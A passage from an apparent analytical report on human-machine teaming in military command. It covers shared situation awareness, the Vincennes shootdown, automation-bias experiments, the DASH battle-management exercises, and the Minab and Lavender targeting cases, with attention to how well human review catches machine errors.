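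Some displays that improved decisions were among those users liked least. In Buçinca's 2021 experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. In the convoy study, the display with a plain reason led to the fewest wrong acceptances, but participants found it less usable than the bare suggestion or the version with the report's age. In a follow-up to Mercado's study, Stowers and colleagues reported that the display that included uncertainty had the most correct acceptances and the lowest usability ratings, but they did not give full statistics.

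The opposite also happens. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people rated flattering replies as higher in quality. An army that chooses software by asking officers which version they prefer could easily buy the worse one. The fuller displays in Mercado's and Tatasciore's experiments improved both satisfaction and performance, but a satisfaction survey alone can't show whether performance improved.

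The evidence that people decide better is strongest when the machine shows them reasons they can quickly check or specific uncertainties about the task. Bracketed numerical ranges clearly help people understand words such as "likely", and source links make them less likely to rely on wrong answers, but neither has been tested much in military decisions. Confidence labels need a fairer test, in which some mistakes matter more than others. Letting people choose the level of detail hasn't made them more accurate, and long explanations have mainly made them more confident.

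Very little of this evidence comes from serving officers. Friedman's participants worked in national security and McGuirl and Sarter's were pilots, but the studies of confidence labels, forced thinking and language-model explanations all used students or the general public. Military research continues, and *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a US Army report on transparency and the handover of tasks. There still seems to be no published experiment in which a working staff plans from language-model summaries with known omissions and researchers count how many omissions the staff finds. Experienced officers might find more than students would because they know what a report ought to contain, but they might find fewer if they have already read several good summaries that night.

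## Can people and machines share a picture of the situation?

An officer who reads her own screen well can still fail if the people and machines around her act on a different understanding. Armies try to prevent this with a common operating picture, a single map of friendly and enemy forces that every headquarters can see. But the same map can mean different things to different people. Suppose it shows a bridge near the besieged town. The engineer sees a 30-tonne weight limit, the logistics officer sees tomorrow's supply route, and the artillery planner sees something to destroy before the enemy crosses. All three have read the symbol correctly, but their plans may conflict.

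To avoid this, all three need to know that the convoy crosses at 06:00 and that the bridge has to stand until then. They don't need identical knowledge. The engineer, for example, doesn't need to know the range of the guns.

### Shared or distributed awareness

Mica Endsley extended her account of situation awareness to teams. She defined team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires, and shared situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness of the items their jobs have in common. If the artillery planner hasn't heard about the 06:00 crossing, the team has failed, even though the logistics officer knows about it.

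In this account, agreement is different from accuracy. Two officers can both be right, one can be right and the other wrong, or they can be wrong in different ways. The most dangerous case is when they make the same mistake, because they won't discover it by comparing notes.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed a rival view in 2006, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of an airline cockpit shows the appeal of this view. Pilots set small markers on the rim of the airspeed dial to show their landing speeds, so they could fly at the right speeds without anyone remembering the numbers. According to Stanton and his colleagues, team members need compatible awareness more than identical awareness, and researchers should trace how each piece of information gets to whoever needs it.

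Endsley objects that a dial holds data but isn't aware of anything. The distributed view seems better for locating information, and Endsley's for checking whether the person who has to decide has received it.

A machine can hold its part of a shared picture without being aware in any human sense. When Microsoft researchers Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) say in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that an AI agent "understands", they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. By that standard, the port's air-defence software would need to store the current cost ratio and airspace status, warn the crew when either was missing or out of date, and change its recommendations when either changed. The last condition needs a separate test, because a program could display the new ratio and still calculate with the old one.

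### Freezing the exercise and asking

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures a person's awareness during a simulation. Researchers freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask questions at each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. They might ask the lieutenant for a track's altitude, whether it is inside the civil corridor, and where it will be in two minutes. They compare her answers with the simulator's records.

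To measure shared awareness, researchers also compare team members' answers. For example, if a freeze covers ten items that both the lieutenant and the launcher operator need, the lieutenant might get items 1 to 8 right and the operator items 3 to 10.

| | Items 1–2 | Items 3–8 | Items 9–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | Right | Right | Wrong | 80% |
| Launcher operator | Wrong | Right | Right | 80% |
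| Do they agree? | No | Yes | No | 60% |

Two people who each score 80% on ten items make four errors between them, so they must agree on at least 60% of the items. This pair agrees on exactly 60%, which makes them as badly matched as possible, but their average score of 80% doesn't show this. For each item, at least one of them has the right answer, so a researcher who scored the team as a whole could give it 100%.

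Suppose both had made the same mistakes on items 9 and 10. Each would still score 80%, but they would agree on everything. The first pair could find its four problem items by comparing answers, while the second pair would need another source to find its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report both accuracy and agreement.

Researchers can also ask people what they expect each other to do. For example, they can ask the lieutenant whether she expects the operator to cancel the shot or wait for her order if the aircraft turns away at eight miles, then ask the operator the same question separately. With software, they can ask the lieutenant what it will recommend if a transponder signal appears, then run that case and compare the result with her answer.

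Pausing a simulation to test operators' awareness of the situation interrupts their work and relies on their memory, even though an operator may sensibly leave a number on the screen instead of memorising it. Francis Durso's alternative keeps the display visible and times how long people take to answer. A review by Endsley found that awareness scores predicted performance well, but critics pointed out that it counted only statistically significant positive correlations, which inflates the average. Good scores are therefore weaker evidence of good decisions than the review suggests.

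### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, linked its radar, computers and missiles, and recorded on tape what the radar detected and what many of the operators did. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the tapes with the crew's testimony.

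The crew misidentified the aircraft early on. Transponders answer radio queries with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout. As it left Bandar Abbas, the ship's identification supervisor selected it on his console, but the device he used to query transponders didn't follow the selected aircraft. The device stayed pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds and picked up Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought weather conditions could have carried the signal unusually far from a military aircraft on the ground.

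The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen. The label was a human inference, but it looked like data to everyone who read the screen.

The error about altitude came near the end. The large screens, which the captain and his main advisers relied on, couldn't show altitude in real time, so each operator had to read it from a small text display at his own console. The captain received correct reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when a petty officer began reporting, wrongly, that it was descending. He was eventually shouting. Three others shared his belief, though perhaps not independently. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

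| | What Aegis recorded | What the large screen showed | What key crew members believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mode III code 6760 only | A label typed by an operator: "F-14" | An Iranian F-14 |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet at missile launch | No live altitude | A descent, which several remembered as reaching about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Could show speed | About 445 knots, according to one operator |
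| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | The airway as a single line | Off the usual civil route and moving to attack |

The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats on his own screen. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books fell off the desks. He had said he would fire at 20 miles but held off. He decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

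Some people nearby had a better picture. An officer on the *Vincennes* saw the aircraft climbing and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two men judged it to be a pilgrim flight. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who didn't recall hearing them. The captain of the *Sides* also judged the aircraft harmless and turned to something else. The admiral in charge approved the engagement by radio, provided the ship gave a warning first, but he had no usable live data link to check the report that it was an F-14.

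In Stanton and Salmon's terms, the two ships had the information between them, but the man making the decision didn't receive it in a form that changed his mind. In Endsley's terms, the men who reported a descent shared the same mistaken belief.

The false picture persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the plane had been outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

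### Why the crew saw a descent

The investigators brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure he was tracking an attacking fighter, he may have unconsciously altered the data to fit that belief. The investigators also thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. An air controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

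Later analysts, including Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma in 2001, have pointed to the Aegis track numbers. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. In the final minutes, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. The tapes show that one operator selected that aircraft for five seconds while it was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the identification supervisor remembered for the airliner. Anyone who still used the old number could have received accurate data about the wrong plane. The investigators ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share a number at the same time. The tapes couldn't show what the captain and his closest advisers had selected on their consoles, so the renumbering is a plausible explanation without direct proof.

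A 1992 thesis in The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, considers the crew's organisation and context as well as stress. The official findings somewhat support this approach. Rogers had rearranged his team for the Persian Gulf, which left his air-warfare adviser handling radio reports on both the air and surface battles. The investigators concluded that this made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently.

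*Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate* (Barton and Chuprevich, 2022), a thesis by two US Marine Corps officers, uses the *Vincennes* case to model how AI might regulate a team's communications. Its cause-and-effect diagrams can give designers ideas, but they can't show that such a machine would have stopped the ship from firing. An automated warning that "track 4131 is climbing" would have had to be heard over gunfire, shouting and a crowded voice circuit.

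Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The Department of Defense investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's computers. But crews shouldn't always believe the machine over each other. The stray Mode II code also came from a machine, and someone needed to check whether it belonged to the track labeled as an F-14.

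Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the cruisers' displays and psychological testing for operators. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress. An altitude arrow would have made the climb much easier to see, but it wouldn't have corrected the label.

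### What each side expects of the other

A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how something works, whereas situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) defines a team's shared mental model as the overlap between its members' models, including their knowledge of how the equipment works and what each member is good at. If the identification supervisor assumed that his query device followed the selected aircraft, his mental model was wrong, which would explain why he misidentified the aircraft from a valid signal.

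Improving the software can also make a crew's correct mental model of it wrong. Suppose an air-defence program misclassifies 20 of every 100 tracks, all of them in rain. The crew has learned this, so it checks every track in rain and corrects all 20. An update cuts the errors to 10, but they now occur in clear weather, when nobody checks. The program's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the team's has fallen from 100% to 90%. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect with people and software in 2019. Developers should tell crews how accurate a new version is overall and where it makes mistakes that the old one didn't.

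Machines also need some model of the people they work with, even if it is only a record of who needs which information and when. Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and colleagues tested this in 2018 with simulated reconnaissance flights in which a program replaced the pilot in a team of three. Teams with the program did about as well overall as all-human teams of novices, but they processed targets less efficiently. The program was also worse at anticipating what its teammates needed to know, so it tended to give them information only when they asked. Lindley and colleagues note that explanation tools often help the person learn about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person.

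### Keeping both pictures current

Facts are the easiest to update. If engineers close a bridge, a sensor or status report can carry the change to the planning software. A new plan needs more care because the software needs a record of which earlier order the plan replaces and which tasks depended on that order. Changes in priorities are the hardest because they often occur in conversation, where no sensor will record them. For example, a commander might tell her deputy that the hospital now matters more than the fuel depot.

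Software could detect some of these changes from what people do. If an officer rejects three fast routes in a row and picks safer ones, the software could ask, "Has protecting the convoy become more important than arriving by noon?" Asking is safer than changing the weights without telling her, because her choices alone don't show why she made them.

People also need to notice when the machine is out of date. Its display needs to show the dates of its orders and data, along with a regular signal confirming that the data feed still works. Without that signal, people can't tell whether a still map means that nothing has moved or that the feed has stopped. Failed predictions are another clue. If the software predicts that convoys will reach a checkpoint at 14:00 and they keep arriving at 16:00, the road speeds it assumes are probably wrong.

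Few teams could check everything continuously. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which team members build a shared understanding, act on it, diverge in their understanding and then rebuild it. They suggest watching for "consequential moments" when the team may need to rebuild. For the port's crew, these might include a shift change, a change in the airspace rules and the return of a lost radio link.

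### When the link fails

If contact breaks, the machine can't receive a new priority and the commander can't confirm what it is doing. She has to predict what it will do based on the last information it received. Suppose a drone loses contact at 10:00 and she cancels its search at 10:10. If she plans as though it received the cancellation, she may send a helicopter into the drone's path.

How long a commander should let a drone continue without contact depends on how quickly her plans change. If a headquarters changes its priorities once every four hours on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change during *t* hours without contact is 1 − exp(−*t*/4). That is 8% after 20 minutes and 39% after two hours. Two hours might be safe for a drone that only takes photographs, but even 20 minutes may be too long for one that can attack. An armed drone's authority to strike could expire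 well before its authority to search.

Acknowledgements help, but they can't give both sides complete certainty. When the commander sends a new route and the vehicle confirms it, the vehicle doesn't know whether she received the confirmation. If she replies that she did, she doesn't know whether her reply arrived. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no number of messages over an unreliable link can produce common knowledge, in which each side knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Designers can instead choose actions that remain safe if the last message was lost. For example, two vehicles crossing a narrow bridge from opposite ends could each wait unless it holds a time slot agreed earlier.

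When contact returns, the machine should report what it did and which order it was following, and receive any changes before it starts anything new. Otherwise, an old command still in the queue could arrive after the order that replaced it.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have tested parts of this process, mostly in civilian work. In a 2025 study by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, 667 people solved problems alone and with AI. People who were better at inferring what others know and intend did better with the AI, but had no such advantage alone. This suggests that a user's understanding of her partner matters even when the partner is software, though it doesn't show that the user and the AI ended up with the same picture of the situation.

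Philippe Laban and colleagues tested the machine's side in the same year. They gave language models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces, partly because the models guessed early and did not revise those guesses. Those models are now old, and the users were simulated. But orders also reach a headquarters in pieces, so a staff should run the same comparison on its current software.

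Keeping a written record for the machine may not be enough. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which files describing a task's context made AI agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success. The research by Lindley and colleagues follows a scientific team, a machine-learning team and their own group. It gives detailed examples of how understanding drifts, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework on new cases.

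Better tools for measuring shared understanding are starting to appear. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) is a dataset of people's mental models, annotated action by action as they collaborate, which could help developers test whether an agent infers those models correctly. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that failures to establish common ground appear to reduce performance measurably. There still seems to be no published experiment in which a military staff and an AI agent plan together, the priorities change halfway through, and researchers question both before and after.

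### A state or an aim

A claim that people and machines share a picture of the situation must be specific to be testable. For example, a tester can check whether a lieutenant and the software had the same value at 10:15 for nine of the ten items they both needed, and whether all nine were correct. A tester can also check whether the lieutenant correctly predicted the software's recommendation in 17 of 20 new cases. A claim that a product "provides shared awareness" describes only a design aim until someone specifies the items, the people and the moment.

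Looser uses of "shared" can hide the problem. Peter Layton's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats human-machine teams as a form of collective thinking. Layton applies this idea to Israeli personnel who reportedly often approved targets from the Lavender system after about 20 seconds, and writes that the balance had shifted towards the machine. But an officer can approve a target in that time without knowing why it is on the list. The officer and the software might then share little, in Endsley's sense, beyond the target's name.

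It is easier to measure whether a person and a machine have stored the same values than whether they understand them the same way. A program and a captain may both record "protect the bridge" as the top priority but disagree about what to do if protecting it would mean losing half the company. Rehearsing hard cases can expose some of these differences. An army could reasonably require a minimum score on the most important items before it lets a machine act while out of contact, and repeat the test whenever the software, the crew or the mission changes.

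## Does human review catch machine errors?

While a machine stays in contact, armies usually rely on another safeguard, a person who reviews each proposal before anyone acts on it. Whether the review is worth the delay depends largely on how many errors the reviewer catches. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

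### Advice on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and overlook evidence against it, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice despite good reasons to accept it.

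The task was a very simple version of the one Patriot missile crews faced in 2003. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation that they believed came from an AI program or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

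Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to rely on it, before further knowledge makes them careful again.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would average 2.5. A person who is guessing loses no accuracy on average by taking even random advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who is easily swayed than about how well a competent reviewer would perform.

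In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

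Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly needs advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Rejecting good information can be disastrous, as it was aboard the *Vincennes*, but this figure probably exaggerates the problem. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the cadet's first answer would already have matched the correct advice, and keeping that answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

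Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their subjects were cadets, who have yet to run an operation, and there still seems to be little comparable evidence from experienced officers. The test also covered only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

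### Random advice about whether to kill

People followed bad advice far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight grey images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They were told that the robot could be wrong, but not that its answers were random, and they never learned who had been right.

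| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot disagreed half the time, and people almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so accuracy averaged over all trials fell by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 68% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

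People had some reason to reverse their answers. They had seen the image for less than a second, were only about 55% confident, and could reasonably expect a machine to remember better. But reviewers often can't check the answer themselves either. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points, even though its answers were random and gave them no new information. A headquarters could similarly become more confident in a target because a person and a machine agree on it, even though the person never had independent evidence.

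Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task doesn't resemble real targeting, and call for tests with military and emergency personnel. People may treat moral advice differently from factual claims. *Robots in the moral loop* reports a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions. Participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and one wrote that it "only sees the end goal". None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. Written comments don't prove what influenced a decision, but these suggest that a reviewer might reject software's recommendation to bomb a school, yet accept its mistaken claim that the school is a barracks.

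### Does the combination beat the machine?

Human review is best judged by comparing a person working with AI to the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer does when approving a target.

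The analysis used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores, so that experiments with different measures can be combined. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which was stronger. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

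One of the studies they discuss shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When the task is to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI makes 27 errors per 100 reviews and people using it make 31, so they introduce more errors than they correct. When the task is to identify birds, people using the AI cut the errors from 27 to 10 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If so, an analyst who knows a town well might catch many errors there but add more than she corrects when she reviews targets in a place she has never studied.

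Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October update covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of AI alone. Dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results, a finding they call exploratory. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

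These averages don't settle the question for weapons, because they mostly count all errors equally. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 30 valid targets out of 1,000, and each refusal does one unit of harm. She also stops two strikes on schools, each of which would do 100 units of harm. An army that measured only accuracy would remove her because she adds 28 errors overall, even though she prevents 170 units of harm on balance.

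### What the DASH exercises measured

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each exercise, six companies and one Air Force team built software for a single part of battle management. The results have encouraged the view that machines already plan better than people.

The task in DASH 2 was to choose the best available weapon for a known target. In an Air Force release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley describes the software as being as accurate as people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, called its error rates "commensurate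 with human error", according to DefenseScoop.

Checking 300 options for each problem would overwhelm a reviewer, who would have three minutes per problem, or 0.6 seconds per option. One company's tool gave valid recommendations only about 70% of the time. At that rate, 90 of the 300 options would be faulty. According to the release, a single correction would have raised the figure above 90%, but this is an estimate. The software could rank its options so that nobody would have to read them all, but the commander would then depend on the ranking.

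DASH 3, in September 2025, asked for complete courses of action. The results come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, another Air Force release:

| | Time | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best software tool | Up to 90% faster, for the software in general | 97% |

The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The release doesn't name the judges or give the other tools' scores or the number of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account gives the marking criteria or reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software, which matters when a service is grading a technology it wants to adopt.

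Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several further caveats. The exercise deliberately took people outside their training and gave them an hour to solve problems involving several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing's spreadsheets and translated its text into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

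An exercise like this can show that software writes plausible plans quickly from clean data. It can't show how the plans would fare against an enemy who tries to corrupt the data. People also had to add the effects of weather by hand. The exercise provides little evidence about whether human review catches the software's errors. The organisers could have planted errors in the plans and counted how many the officers found, but neither release reports such a test.

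Errors may be especially hard to catch when a machine makes few of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 30 good plans in a row has learned to expect that the next one will be good too.

### Maven and the time for each target

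The same problem arises in real war with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets in data from many sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

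Journalists have reported that the number of targets the system could handle rose from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. A counted target does not necessarily lead to a strike, because commanders may reject it or never get to it. Still, someone has to review each target that goes forward.

Suppose a headquarters has 15 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, for a total of 120 hours. They could spend 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, or 1.4 minutes on each of 5,000. Reviewing 5,000 targets at 7.2 minutes each would take 600 hours, or 75 reviewers.

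When reviewers have less time, the number of errors they miss can grow faster than the number of targets. In a hypothetical example, 2% of targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of these when they have 7.2 minutes but only 20% when they have 1.4 minutes. The share of all targets that are wrong and missed therefore doubles, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
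| Wrong targets | 20 | 100 |
| Caught in review | 12 | 20 |
| Missed | 8 | 80 |

The reviewers catch more wrong targets than before, but they also miss ten times as many. A report that counted only their catches would make them look more effective. Nobody seems to have published real catch rates, which would matter even more under the revised US targeting doctrine because it expects AI to initiate actions while people monitor.

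More time helps only if the reviewer can use it. In 7.2 minutes, she can open a file, read the date of the latest image and compare it with a map. She probably can't get a new image or reach an analyst who knows the site. For some targets, she has to choose between waiting until the next day and approving them on old information.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death tolls differ. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, gives Bloomberg's figure of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the prosecutor in Minab, who in April counted 156 dead, including 120 students and 26 teachers. *Pentagon delays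 standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168.

The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not published its report by mid-October. According to The Straits Times, officials said the inquiry had been almost complete for months, and advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. CNN reported in July that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

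The public therefore knows about the findings only through journalists and their sources. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* recounts preliminary findings from early March that American forces hit the school with a Tomahawk missile because of outdated targeting information. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI as contributing causes.

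Bloomberg, citing officials, also gave an account of how this happened. The site had changed, but the targeting information was out of date. An analyst had left a note in a system that wasn't connected to the one used for targeting. The military had shortened its review, and people expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

In Bloomberg's account, the mistake about the school began with old information, and people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was current. That is an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments couldn't test. The phrase "over-reliance on AI" could suggest a different error, in which a program picked out the school and a person obeyed.

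Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If nobody had required Maven to check the age of intelligence, the software could have worked as designed while its users relied on a check that didn't exist. If Maven was supposed to do so and failed, the software or its data connections would be at least partly at fault. The unpublished report might show which happened, and whether anyone had tested what Maven did with an old record.

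Specialists in civilian harm might also have caught the mistake, because they have a reason to ask what a building is used for today, which a reviewer whose job is to keep targets moving through the process might lack. A resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which DeCamp quotes, alleges that he had dismantled the department's system for reducing civilian harm before the strike. The allegation comes from a political opponent of his policy and is not a finding about Minab.

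### Lavender and the dispute over 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Lavender system, which identifies people instead of buildings as targets, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said a check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time.

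If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Checking a person's sex would catch the error if a woman was using a militant's old phone. It wouldn't catch the other errors the sources described, such as a man with the same name as a militant, or a police officer whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's. Even a reviewer who always did the check correctly would therefore approve most of the mistakes.

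The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. This would shift much of the responsibility from the reviewer to whoever set the threshold, because with a threshold of 90%, some targets will be wrong even when every reviewer follows the rules.

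The accounts are compatible, since a force can set a low threshold and also review targets hastily. The military's reply describes a rule requiring independent examination, but the rule doesn't show how often that examination took place. Approval logs could settle much of the dispute.

### Four causes, and which reviews could address them

A reviewer may approve a wrong target for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. One reason is trusting the machine too much, and Minab and Lavender are often presented as examples of this.

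| Cause | What happens | Review that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The record is wrong, and the software reproduces it | A check against a source the software didn't use |
| Misleading display | The system holds a date or a doubt, but the screen hides it | Opening the original record; a better display would help more |
| Too little time | The reviewer could find the error but has to move on | More reviewers, or fewer targets |
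| Excess trust | The reviewer has the time and evidence but doesn't look | Forming a view first; regular tests with planted errors |

If Bloomberg's account is right, bad data was the main problem at Minab. A second reviewer would have helped only by checking a different source. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one wrong target in five. If their misses are independent, only one wrong target in 25 gets past both. But if both miss the error because they look at the same old image, which doesn't show it, the second review adds nothing. The most promising check was to look for other records of the site, which might have turned up the analyst's note, or to get a recent image.

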